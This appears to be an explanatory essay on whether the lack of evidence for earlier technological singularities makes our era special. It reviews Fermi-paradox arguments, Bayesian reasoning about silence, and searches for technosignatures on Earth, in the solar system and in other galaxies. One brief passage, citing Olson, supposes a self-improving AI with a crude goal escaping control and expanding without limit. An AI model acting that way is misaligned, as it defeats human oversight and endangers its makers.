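# The Absence of Earlier Technological Singularities and Whether Our Era Is Special

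## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

An intelligence transition, which many writers call a technological singularity, occurs when a civilization produces intelligence, usually machine intelligence, that surpasses its makers and can remake its surroundings on a large scale. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and our Galaxy alone has some hundred billion stars. If humans can bring about such a transition, others may well have done so before us, and we might expect to see the results. But nobody has found a sign of any other technological civilization (the Fermi observation). Some philosophers and scientists take this as evidence that no earlier transition happened, and conclude that humanity, or the period we live in, is special.

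The idea of the transition comes from writing about computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the event its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran these experiments faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals, and at that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded".

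### How the question arose

People argued from the silence of extraterrestrials long before anyone connected that silence with machines. In *Planets are inhabited by living creatures*, the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1933) set out to prove that countless planets have inhabitants. He listed two existing objections, that such beings would have visited the Earth and that they would have shown us some sign of themselves. He replied that the time for a visit has not come yet, that our instruments are too weak to detect the signs, and that more advanced beings may think humans are not ready to learn of them. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000), in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence*, credit him with anticipating both Fermi's question and some of the answers later writers gave in the 1970s.

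Over lunch at Los Alamos, very probably in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, meaning visitors from other planets. *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report by Eric Jones, collects letters from the three people at the table with him. All three remembered the question. Herbert York, who remembered much more than the other two, wrote that Fermi estimated the chances of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. In York's account, Fermi then suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it.

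Writers disagree about how much of the later argument is Fermi's. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the phrase "Fermi paradox" to 1977 and argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never the existence of extraterrestrials. This reading relies on the closing remarks in York's letter, which York called hazy and advised Jones to discount. The calculation that visitors were overdue comes earlier in the letter and is already most of what people mean by the paradox. A reply to Gray, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), treats the label as unimportant and the problem as the central one for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

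The argument took its modern form in 1975. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with first making the paradox explicit. Viewing wrote that, by all our logic, "they must be there. And yet we do not see them." He saw two possible explanations, that intelligent life is much rarer than people believe or that somebody has kept our region of space in its natural state. The astronomer Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, accepted only the first. Hart started from the premise that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now, which he named Fact A. He argued that if there had been others in the Galaxy, they would have colonized it, which he estimated would take no more than about two million years. He concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist."

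Five years later the physicist Frank Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating machines of roughly human intelligence. This brought the old question close to the idea of an intelligence transition, because what spreads is now something a civilization built. Gray reports that Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he cut off NASA's SETI program for the following year. According to Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, the astronomer David Kipping has since extended the idea to any "artificial infection", which could be a colonization program, an interstellar pathogen or a population of AI-powered machines that copy themselves.

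### The premises

Applied to intelligence transitions, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence transitions are possible.
2. There has been time and room for some to happen before ours.
3. An earlier transition would have left signs that we could see.
4. We see no such signs.
5. So earlier transitions are absent or very few.
6. So we are special.

The argument needs transitions to be likely as well as possible. If they can happen but almost never do, the sky will be empty however many civilizations there have been. Vinge thought that a singularity would happen if it could, because every advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that banning it only lets someone else get it first. But he also described a possible world without a singularity, in which single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much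 as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware stops improving before it closes the gap. AI progress since then has made that world look unlikely. Still, nobody has observed a completed transition anywhere, so any estimate of how often civilizations reach one is a guess.

The time and room available for earlier technological species are easier to quantify. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, cites calculations that Earth-like planets began forming more than 9 billion years ago and have a median age of about 6.4 billion years, nearly 2 billion years older than the Earth. The same review estimates that colonizing the Galaxy would take between one million and a hundred million years. Crawford adds that the relevant number is how many technological species have ever existed. In a deliberately optimistic example, one arises in the Galaxy each year and lasts a thousand years. Only about a thousand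 would be alive today, but some ten billion would have existed, and any of them might have left something behind. The ages of planets do not show how long evolution usually takes to produce a species with computers on a lifeless planet. Crawford supposes that it takes about as long as it did on Earth, which is the only known case.

Most of the disagreement is over whether an earlier singularity would have left visible signs. Claiming that it would requires predicting what minds beyond ours would do, and by Vinge's definition such predictions fail at a singularity. Hart's argument partly avoids this problem because it needs no theory of alien motives. If the inhabitants of one planet cared only for spiritual contemplation, that might explain why they stayed at home in a given millennium, but they could change their minds in the next, and we could infer nothing from their habits about the species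 around other stars. An explanation based on motives has to cover every species at every time, because Hart's argument needs only one species that spreads.

Gray challenges the argument differently, by listing four assumptions behind "colonizing the galaxy": interstellar travel is feasible, the Galaxy would fill up quickly, Earth would be among the colonized worlds, and the Galaxy would stay colonized for many millions or billions of years. Some of these are easier to accept if the colonizers are machines, which can work where life cannot survive, but the argument still needs all four if the evidence we expect is the colonizers' presence on Earth.

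"We see none" can also mean two things. Hart's Fact A was about the Earth. Ćirković extends it to mean that nobody from elsewhere has taken over the Earth or the rest of the solar system. This is about as certain as a fact can be for the Earth, but Ćirković concedes that the lack of any trace of visits in the whole solar system is still "an act of faith", given the volume of space involved. The Fermi observation is broader and covers anything detectable at any distance. It doesn't require aliens to have come here, but it does depend on astronomers having looked for them.

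The whole argument assumes that the Earth is ordinary, which Ćirković calls Copernicanism. Without this assumption, nobody could infer from "it is happening here" that "it should have happened elsewhere". Yet line 6 contradicts it. Gray points out that this makes the argument a *reductio ad absurdum*, a proof that at least one assumption is false because together they lead to a falsehood. A *reductio* doesn't show which assumption to drop, and the astronomer Carl Sagan and Tipler disagreed about this in the early 1980s. According to *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Sagan kept the Copernican principle and therefore the belief that extraterrestrials exist, while Tipler concluded that there were none, as the simplest explanation of the missing probes.

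### Rare, early and pivotal

"Special" covers three separate claims, and none of them follows from the absence of earlier transitions without a further premise.

Humanity may be rare, meaning that few civilizations like ours arise. This follows from line 5 only if we also assume that civilizations like ours usually go on to a transition. Otherwise, the Galaxy could have held thousands of societies at our level that all died out or reached some technical limit, and it would look the same as it does now.

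Alternatively, we may be early, among the first of the civilizations that will ever arise. Hart concluded that we are the first civilization in the Galaxy, but that could be true whether a million more follow or none do. We are early in an interesting sense only if the universe goes on producing civilizations long after us, and the silence so far, which is evidence about the past, doesn't show that it will.

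The claim that our time is pivotal, meaning that what happens in it decides an unusually large share of the future, requires the most assumptions. It assumes that a transition is within our reach and fairly near, that its results will spread and last, and that what people do now affects how it goes. A civilization could be alone in the observable universe and still be a million years away from such a transition, or about to collapse. If we see no other civilizations because societies at our stage nearly always collapse, their absence is a reason to expect a short future, with little in it for us to decide.

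The philosopher Derek Parfit and the essayist Holden Karnofsky both reason from an apparently empty universe or Galaxy to the idea that the present may be critical to its whole history. Parfit did so in a 2015 talk quoted in MacAskill's *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), and Karnofsky in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. MacAskill doubts that we live at the most influential time, and Gray rejects the earlier step of inferring from silence that other civilizations are absent.

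### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Robert Freitas, in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), calls the argument from silence a formally invalid inference. As deductive logic it is: from "if others existed, we would probably see them" and "we do not see them", nothing follows with certainty. But evidence seldom works by deduction. What we want to know is how far the silence should shift our beliefs, and for that the tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. In its simplest form Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, reads:

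odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Seeing no signs of earlier transitions is stronger evidence against them if we would probably have seen signs had they been common. For example, we might start with even odds on two hypotheses, that earlier transitions are common and that there were none. If there were none, silence (seeing no signs) is certain. If they are common and we had a 0.9 chance of seeing signs, silence has a probability of 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 10 to 1 in favor of "none", and the probability of "common" drops from 50% to 1/11, or about 9%. If our chance of seeing signs were only 0.2, silence would have a probability of 0.8 under "common", the ratio would be 1.25 to 1, and the probability of "common" would drop only to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

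Failing to find something is evidence against it if its existence would have made finding it more likely, but the evidence is strong only if we would very probably have found it. Gray remarks that two hundred years ago one could have said of the dinosaurs that "they are not here", even though their bones were in the ground. The starting odds also matter. Someone who began 99% sure that transitions are common would still be about 91% sure after evidence of 10 to 1 against.

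Gray's four assumptions fit into this scheme, where doubts about them weaken the argument but don't invalidate it. Gray draws the stronger conclusion that an argument with so many doubtful steps cannot be valid. If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, and a visible takeover of the Earth requires all four, the chance of seeing one is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Seeing none then lowers the probability of "common" from 50% to about 37%.

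Large numbers of civilizations can make the argument much stronger, depending on what keeps them quiet. Hart found it implausible that every one of 10,000 civilizations had destroyed itself. If each had a 99.9% chance of doing so, independently, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 22,000. But if the same obstacle stops them all, such as machines being unable to survive a trip between the stars, we are no more likely to see signs of 10,000 civilizations than of one. Hart and Gray disagree largely because they consider different kinds of obstacles. Hart mostly has in mind ones that vary from one civilization to the next, such as taste and politics, while Gray's first assumption is about physics and engineering, which are the same for everybody.

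Silence can also mislead when the method of observation limits what could be found. Suppose a biologist drags a net through a lake and catches only fish longer than ten centimeters. If the mesh lets shorter fish slip through, the biologist would have made the same catch in a lake full of small fish. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the catch is no evidence either way about whether the lake has small fish. With a finer mesh, the same catch would have been good evidence that it has none. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses fishing as an example of an observation selection effect. In the case of the empty sky, the observer plays the role of the net. The evidence is biased because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

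Fact A is open to this suspicion. Crawford notes that if others had appropriated the Earth, we would not be here with our own evolutionary history intact. Anyone who wonders where everybody is will therefore be on a planet that nobody took, whether such takeovers are common or never happen. How much this weakens Fact A as evidence depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, and the two main rules for doing so, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, conflict. The same problem does not arise for a transition in a distant galaxy, since its light could have reached us even if its machines had not.

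## What traces would an earlier transition leave, and what have searches found?

Finding no traces is strong evidence against an earlier transition only where we would probably have noticed one, so it matters what people have looked for and how thoroughly. A civilization that remakes its surroundings has to move matter, which leaves objects and altered rock, and use energy, which leaves heat. It may also send signals, on purpose or by accident. Searches of our solar system could find something as small as a speck of dust, but they cover only one planetary system. Searches of other galaxies cover billions of stars at a time but can detect only engineering on an enormous scale.

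### The Earth

In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) examined whether geologists could tell if another species had built an industrial civilization on Earth tens of millions of years ago, and what the evidence would look like. They named the hypothesis after a race of reptiles in *Doctor Who*. Both strongly doubt that such a civilization existed.

Fossils and ruins would probably not reveal an earlier transition. All the dinosaurs that ever lived have left a few thousand nearly complete skeletons, or a handful for every 100,000 years. A species as young as ours could be missing from the fossil record, and humans have had industry for only about 300 years. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and geologists can reach only a tiny part of any land surface more than 2.5 million years old. Ocean sediments go back no further than about 170 million years, because the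 ocean crust recycles itself. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossilized individuals from a civilization more than about four million years old.

Chemical traces spread more widely. Our industry will leave a layer a few centimeters thick in ocean sediment. Coal and oil come from living things, which contain a smaller share of the isotope carbon-13 than most other carbon. Burning half a trillion tons of fossil carbon has therefore lowered the share of carbon-13 in the air and sea. Warming changes the oxygen isotopes in shells, fertilizer changes the nitrogen isotopes in mud, and mining and manufacturing add metals such as lead and chromium.

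Natural events can leave much the same traces. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, a large amount of carbon poor in carbon-13 entered the air and ocean, perhaps in less than 5,000 years. Temperatures rose by 5 to 7°C, and concentrations of several metals rose sharply. Schmidt and Frank note that almost all the changes found so far go in the same direction as the changes humans are causing now and are of similar size. Volcanic activity at the time offers a natural explanation. Today's changes look much faster, but burrowing animals and uneven sedimentation blur old layers, so geologists may not be able to tell whether an event began over a few centuries or a few millennia.

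Some markers would be much harder to attribute to natural causes. Plutonium-244, which could come from a large nuclear war, has a half-life of about 81 million years and no known natural source except exploding stars. About 60% of any that fell 56 million years ago would remain. Plastics and synthetic molecules might also survive, although nobody knows for how long. But another species might never have made plastics or fought a nuclear war, and the more common markers that Schmidt and Frank discuss also have natural sources.

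Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, is more confident than Schmidt and Frank. He thinks geologists would probably have noticed a species with effects like ours, at least within the past few hundred million years. Plate tectonics has dragged almost all older evidence underground. The comparison with the Thermal Maximum is a reason to side with Schmidt and Frank, since geologists noticed that layer but had no reason to suspect industry.

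An industrial species that burned coal for three centuries and died out would have failed to reach an intelligence transition. The Earth's surface does rule out a transition that took over the planet and stayed, which is Hart's Fact A again. We could still have missed a short-lived industry, or machines that arose here and left.

### The solar system

Wright also considers where the remains of a spacefaring species from our solar system might survive. On Venus, a runaway greenhouse and volcanic resurfacing may have destroyed everything. Wind and dust on Mars wear down exposed objects but may bury and protect others. On the Moon, micrometeorites eventually destroy anything left on the surface. Loose objects in space drift under the pressure of sunlight or collide with other objects. The best places to look are therefore under the ground on Mars, the Moon and the asteroids, or in the outer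 solar system, all of which people have hardly searched.

The same goes for probes from other stars. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, assume that such a probe would be 1 to 10 meters across and ask how sure we can be that none is here. If we have searched a fraction *f* of a region finely enough to see a probe, we would have missed one with probability 1 − *f*. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem then gives:

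probability that the region is empty = 1 / (2 − *f*)

The estimated value of *f* for the Earth is between 0.7 and 1, so the probability that no probe is here is at least three-quarters. For the Moon, the estimate is at most 0.5, which makes the probability at most two-thirds. For Mars, *f* is at most 0.1, and the probability is barely above one-half. For the asteroid belt and the more distant Kuiper belt, *f* is at most a thousandth, so having found no probes there is almost no evidence that there are none.

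Maps have improved since then, mostly those of the Moon. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's pictures show details half a meter across (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, *The Search for Technosignatures*, 2026). Orbiters have photographed about 1% of Mars at a resolution of one meter, but the global map's resolution is 100 meters. The best resolution for a large body in the asteroid belt is about 400 meters, for Ceres. For the moons of Uranus, it is about 10 kilometers. A bus-sized probe would be invisible on nearly all of these maps.

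A photograph is also of little use until somebody examines it. Vidal and colleagues report that machine-learning programs have picked out the Apollo 15 landing site in lunar images, but nobody has systematically searched the whole collection. Even then, a ten-meter satellite and a ten-meter boulder would look alike, as Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu point out. Their figure of 0.5 for the Moon therefore seems generous.

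People can also find something without knowing what it is. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives the example of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, which petroleum geologists found decades before anyone understood its significance. The paper also suggests looking on the Moon and asteroids for isotopes left by artificial nuclear reactors. According to the paper, this will probably happen as a side effect of mining there.

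Searches of the space around the Earth have produced one continuing dispute. Photographic plates from Palomar Observatory show nine starlike points on April 12, 1950, seven years before the first satellite. The points are missing from a plate taken half an hour earlier. One analysis attributes them to flaws in the photographic emulsion. The astronomer Beatriz Villarroel and her team replied that such points are less common inside the Earth's shadow, as expected if they are sunlight reflecting off objects in orbit. Vidal and colleagues cite a 2026 study that challenges this result. The plates are weak evidence until the dispute is settled.

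Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, looked for flashes inside Earth's shadow in modern images. Satellites in full shadow reflect no sunlight, so a flash there must come from something that makes its own light. They found some uncatalogued flashes that need following up. But the method works only for probes that are still active, and a very old one may well have stopped working. *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) points out that the Voyager spacecraft will emit no radio signals by the time they reach other stars.

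The solar system has a great advantage as a place to search, because objects can accumulate there for billions of years, while radio astronomers can detect only a civilization whose signals are arriving now. Crawford therefore wants searches for artifacts to run alongside the astronomical ones. He is especially interested in industrial dust, because a spacefaring civilization could hardly avoid making it and might be unable to stop it from drifting between the stars, even if it wanted to hide.

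In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) calculated what we could learn about this dust from a cubic meter of lunar soil. Tough grains about 0.3 micrometers in radius could travel thousands of light-years, and a few would hit the Moon slowly enough to survive. If a search of a cubic meter found none, we could rule out that Sun-like stars typically shed more than about a tenth of the Earth's mass in long-lasting artificial particles over the history of the Galaxy. That is roughly the mass of Mars per star, so even this result would exclude only very heavy production of such particles across the Galaxy. Nobody has done the search yet.

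Observations of the solar system have so far ruled out little beyond the most obvious traces. Crawford thinks that if its planets had been colonized, even in the distant past, we could not have missed it. A swarm of machines that turned whole worlds into more machines would be just as hard to miss, but we could very easily have overlooked a few hundred dormant probes in the asteroid belt.

### Heat from stars in the Milky Way

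A civilization that uses starlight must eventually release the energy as heat, which its collectors would give off as infrared radiation. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this radiation. People now call any large set of collectors around a star a Dyson sphere, even if it is a loose swarm of solar panels. A star inside one would look brighter in infrared than other stars of its type, and somewhat dimmer in visible light.

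Dust around a young star also gives off infrared light, which is the main difficulty in searching for heat from structures built around stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars using data from the Gaia satellite, the 2MASS survey and the infrared telescope WISE. It found seven candidates with unexplained infrared light and no obvious signs of youth. All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars. Between 7% and 17% of each candidate's total light seemed to be infrared.

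Other astronomers suspected that the infrared light came from something behind the stars. At these wavelengths, WISE blurs a point of light over 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a dusty galaxy in nearly the same direction would blend into the star's image. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources within about 5 arcseconds of three candidates, A, B and G. M dwarfs seldom give off steady radio waves that we can detect, while galaxies with active black holes often do.

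The James Webb Space Telescope has since settled two more cases, candidates D and E, which had no radio source nearby. Its images, reported by Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, show a separate galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometers, the star supplies only about 2% of the light in D and 10% in E. A Dyson sphere would have been far too close to its star for the telescope to separate them.

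The list of candidates has grown to ten, which the third *Project Hephaistos* paper (2026) examines. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checked nine of them against older images and surveys. It reports clear contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, and marginal evidence for H and J. It found no obvious signs of contamination for D, E, F or I. But D and E turned out to have galaxies behind them, so a clean archival result gives little reason to think F and I are uncontaminated.

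This should not be surprising in a search of five million stars. If one star in a million has a dusty galaxy almost exactly behind it, the sample will contain about five such stars, and a search for unusual infrared light will pick them out.

The near-total lack of candidates makes it very unlikely that a civilization has enclosed any sizable share of the Galaxy's stars in a way that this search could recognize. If large, warm Dyson spheres surrounded even one star in 10,000, a typical sample of five million would contain about 500. But five million is only about one in 20,000 of the Galaxy's stars, so a civilization with a few thousand spheres could easily have none in the sample. An earlier Hephaistos study of stars out to about 16,000 light-years could set only weak limits on spheres that let much of the starlight through, because natural dust explains a small infrared excess equally well.

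Crawford cites work suggesting that abandoned swarms grind themselves down fairly quickly by astronomical standards. If so, a search for heat would find civilizations that still maintain their structures, or did so recently, and miss most of the dead ones.

### Radio and laser signals

Astronomers have searched for artificial radio signals for more than sixty years and have confirmed none. Villarroel and colleagues summarize the best limits. A 2017 search between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz implies that fewer than 0.1% of the star systems within about 160 light-years have a transmitter stronger than 10 trillion watts. A 2020 search over a wider band found no transmitters above about a trillion watts. Both limits assume the transmitter is always on and either broadcasts in every direction or points at us. The searches would have missed a beam aimed elsewhere or one that switches on for an hour a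 year.

Searches so far have covered a tiny fraction of the possibilities. A searcher has to choose where to point the telescope, when, at what frequency, and what form of signal to look for. Breakthrough Listen, the most comprehensive program, began in 2015 with a plan to observe a million stars, about one in 100,000 of the stars in the Galaxy. Its share of the whole search space is even smaller, because one has to multiply that fraction by the fraction of frequencies covered, the fraction of the time that a telescope was pointing at each star, and so on.

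Astronomers have also searched for lasers and found none. They could detect a 60-megawatt laser sent through a ten-meter aperture from about 100 light-years away by examining the spectrum of its star, but they have sampled only limited parts of the range of possible pulses, colors and directions.

Distance makes these results even less informative about civilizations that stay at home. In Crawford's optimistic example, about a thousand civilizations are alive in the Galaxy today, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, so the limit for systems within 160 light-years does not apply to them. The limit is more relevant to a civilization that has spread throughout the Galaxy, since it would have outposts among the nearest stars. But it applies only if the civilization's machines communicate by powerful, constant broadcasts, and there is no particular reason to expect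 that.

### Heat from other galaxies

A civilization that used much of the starlight in its galaxy is often called a Type III civilization, after a scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. It would change how the whole galaxy looks, so searches for such galaxies provide the most direct evidence about transitions that spread a long way.

A 2015 survey led by Roger Griffith sorted about 100,000 extended infrared sources from WISE by color, but ordinary dusty galaxies limited what it could detect. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026), its limits correspond to civilizations that capture at least 50 to 80% of a galaxy's starlight. A galaxy whose civilization captured less could be mistaken for one with many newborn stars or a bright black hole at its center.

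In 2016, Brian Lacki searched for a more extreme case, a galaxy entirely enclosed in a screen only slightly warmer than the faint radiation that fills space. He found none in a catalog from the Planck satellite, a result that covers about three million galaxies. He concluded that Type III societies effectively don't exist in the observable universe. Curtis and colleagues object that the result applies only to complete and very cold enclosures. The search reached galaxies like ours out to more than two billion light-years. We see the farthest of them as they were about two billion years ago, and they may have changed since.

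In 2026 a team led by B.-L. Huang reported that waste heat could account for no more than 1.7 to 2.9% of the starlight in about 20,000 nearby galaxies. These limits are far lower than the 2015 ones, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. The team treated all the infrared light it measured as possibly artificial and divided a typical value for the sample by the brightness of the Milky Way, so the percentages don't describe any particular galaxy. It also left out galaxies whose colors suggested active black holes or bursts of star formation, although a galaxy full of Dyson spheres might have the same colors.

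Curtis and colleagues studied 129 nearby galaxies in detail. They fitted each galaxy's light, from the ultraviolet to the infrared, with a model containing stars, gas, dust, a central black hole and, optionally, Dyson spheres. The model conserves energy, so any starlight the spheres absorb is re-emitted as heat. Dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat, but it reddens the starlight that gets through, which helps distinguish it from the spheres.

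To find out what they could detect, the researchers added artificial swarms to the data. They made 11 versions of each galaxy, in which swarms at room temperature captured between 0 and 50% of the starlight, and ran the analysis on all 1,419. In old galaxies with little dust or star formation, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 to 5%. In spiral galaxies like ours, a swarm had to capture about 20% to be detected. The light from all 129 real galaxies could be explained without a swarm.

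From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms capturing a quarter of the starlight. If a fraction *p* of galaxies had such swarms, the chance of finding none in 129 would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. Their limit is slightly higher because the method would miss some swarms, mostly in dusty galaxies. By the same reasoning, the 2015 survey suggests that fewer than about one galaxy in 30,000 has collectors capturing most of its starlight, provided the survey would have recognized every such galaxy.

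Hot dust around black holes can still be mistaken for Dyson spheres. In the galaxy M77, the model with Dyson spheres attributed 18% of the starlight to them because of dust near the central black hole. When Curtis and colleagues excluded the center, the figure fell to 10%, with a large uncertainty. They recommend the outskirts of quiet galaxies as the best places to look next. About ten million galaxies have archival infrared data, but with the all-sky surveys alone, the method can't detect swarms that account for less than about 15% of the starlight in any type of galaxy.

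Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours, using their method to search the Sun's neighborhood. Humanity has about a tenth of a square kilometer of solar panels in space, which is far too little to detect. Even a complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be about ten times too faint. The astronomer would confidently detect us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within roughly 16 to 33 light-years.

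A transition could therefore remake a planetary system in a neighboring galaxy without our noticing. It could also spread across a whole galaxy and remain invisible if it used only a few percent of the starlight. Lacki has pointed out that faint stars are the most numerous and longest-lived, which makes them a natural choice for a civilization planning far ahead, and that most of a galaxy's brightness comes from its few brightest stars. Searches so far have done well at excluding civilizations that take most of their galaxy's light, but poorly at excluding those that use less.

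| Scale | Transition that the evidence excludes or makes very unlikely | Transition that we would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | One that took over the planet and stayed | One whose machines left long ago; also, short-lived industries more than about four million years old |
| Solar system | One that colonized the planets openly or used whole worlds as raw material | Probes up to about 10 meters across almost anywhere beyond the Earth; buried structures; industrial dust |
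| Milky Way, heat | One that surrounded a sizable share of stars with large, warm collectors | A few thousand Dyson spheres; sparse swarms; ruins that have ground down |
| Milky Way, signals | One that put constant, very powerful radio transmitters around more than 0.1% of nearby stars | Narrow beams aimed elsewhere; brief or weak signals; unsearched frequencies; civilizations that no longer transmit |
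| Other galaxies | One that captures most of the starlight, except in very few galaxies; one that captures a quarter of it, in more than 2.6% of galaxies | Use of a few percent of the starlight; collectors around faint stars only; anything confined to one planetary system; anything too recent for its light to have reached us |

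## How far could one earlier transition have spread by now?

If machines from an earlier transition stay near the star where they arose, our untouched solar system is evidence about only one planetary system, but if they spread, it is evidence about every place from which they could have reached us by now. Depending on how fast the machines travel and how long ago they set out, that region could cover our own Galaxy alone or several hundred million galaxies.

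### Crossing the Galaxy

Hart pictured colonists who fly to nearby stars, settle there and eventually launch ships of their own. At a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) and without pausing between trips, they would cross the Galaxy in 650,000 years, according to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*. Hart's figure of two million years includes time for each colony to build its ships.

Ornstein noted in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982) that Tipler's machines avoid the fragility of humanlike travelers and the cost of supporting them. Each is a von Neumann machine, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself from raw materials and a set of instructions. It arrives at a star, makes copies, and sends them on to other stars. The builders pay for a few probes, and the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species",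 as Tipler wrote in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Tipler allowed about 300 million years for the probes to fill the Galaxy, or roughly 3% of the Galaxy's age.

The result depends little on how fast the machines copy themselves. The engineer Robert Freitas designed a probe in 1980 that would take 500 years to copy itself. If the wave advances in hops of ten light-years at 0.1c, each flight takes 100 years. A 500-year stop after each flight makes the crossing six times as long, or about four million years. With stops of 40,000 years, the crossing would still take about 260 million years.

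Sagan and his colleague William Newman objected to both versions in the early 1980s. They argued against Hart that only crowded planets launch ships (summarized in Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019, *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*). A civilization that lasts must keep its population growth low, so its colonies would fill up slowly, and the wave of colonization might need longer than the age of the Galaxy. They also expected any civilization's colonizing phase to end. If that phase lasted less than three million years, we shouldn't expect the Earth to have been colonized. Neither argument applies well to machines, because a probe programmed to copy itself would do so whether or not a planet had filled up.

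They argued against Tipler that nobody would build such probes. Copying errors would accumulate, and the mutated machines might consume their makers, so any prudent civilization would ban them. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts that such a ban would hold, since a few people in one civilization could break it. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) similarly argues that staying at home requires everyone to agree, because anyone who launches one spacecraft can start the expansion.

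The danger that worried Sagan and Newman could also start an expansion. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2014) includes an accidental AI catastrophe among the possible causes. A self-improving AI with a crude goal, such as maximizing its performance, would have no reason to stop at the edge of its home planet or galaxy. Caution would reduce the number of deliberate launches but would not stop machines that had already escaped control.

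### Gaps in a colonized Galaxy

Colonization can spread across the Galaxy and still miss some places. In 1998 the physicist Geoffrey Landis modeled it as percolation, the process by which a liquid seeps through porous rock. In his model, ships had a maximum range, and some colonies permanently stopped sending them. In models of this kind, the expansion dies out if too many colonies stop. If barely enough keep sending ships, it continues but leaves large regions empty, and the Earth could be in one of them. This explanation for why colonists haven't reached us doesn't require every colony to have the same motives.

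Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculated when such gaps appear. They define

η = f ρ d³

where ρ is the number of stars per unit of volume, f is the fraction of them with somewhere to settle, and d is the range of a ship. This is roughly the number of usable systems within reach. (This f is unrelated to the filled fraction in Kipping's model below.) When η is above about 0.88, nearly all usable systems belong to one connected network. Near the Sun, a range of ten light-years gives η = 2.3f, so the network holds together if at least 38% of systems are usable. If only 10% are, η is 0.23, and a wave soon runs out of places to go.

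That is true only if the stars stand still, as they do in most of the earlier models. Stars near the Sun move at about 30 kilometers per second relative to one another, and the fastest at about 100. A colony with no usable system in range can wait until one drifts past. Even if ships added almost no speed, the fastest stars would carry settlements across 100,000 light-years in about 300 million years. So limited range alone can't keep a region empty for billions of years.

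Lasting gaps need colonies that die. If a colony survives for a time Tₛ on average, and takes a time Tₗ to found another when there are plenty of empty systems, the share of usable systems that are settled levels off at

X = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ

For example, colonies that last a million years and can found a new one every 200,000 years would occupy 80% of the usable systems. If colonies die out sooner than they can found new ones, the formula predicts that everyone dies out. But in one simulation, where colonies lasted 125,000 years and needed about 210,000 to found another, small clusters survived where usable systems happened to be close together, because neighbors kept resettling systems whose colonies had died. Most of the space around these clusters stayed empty, and a system had an 89% chance of going at least a million years without settlers.

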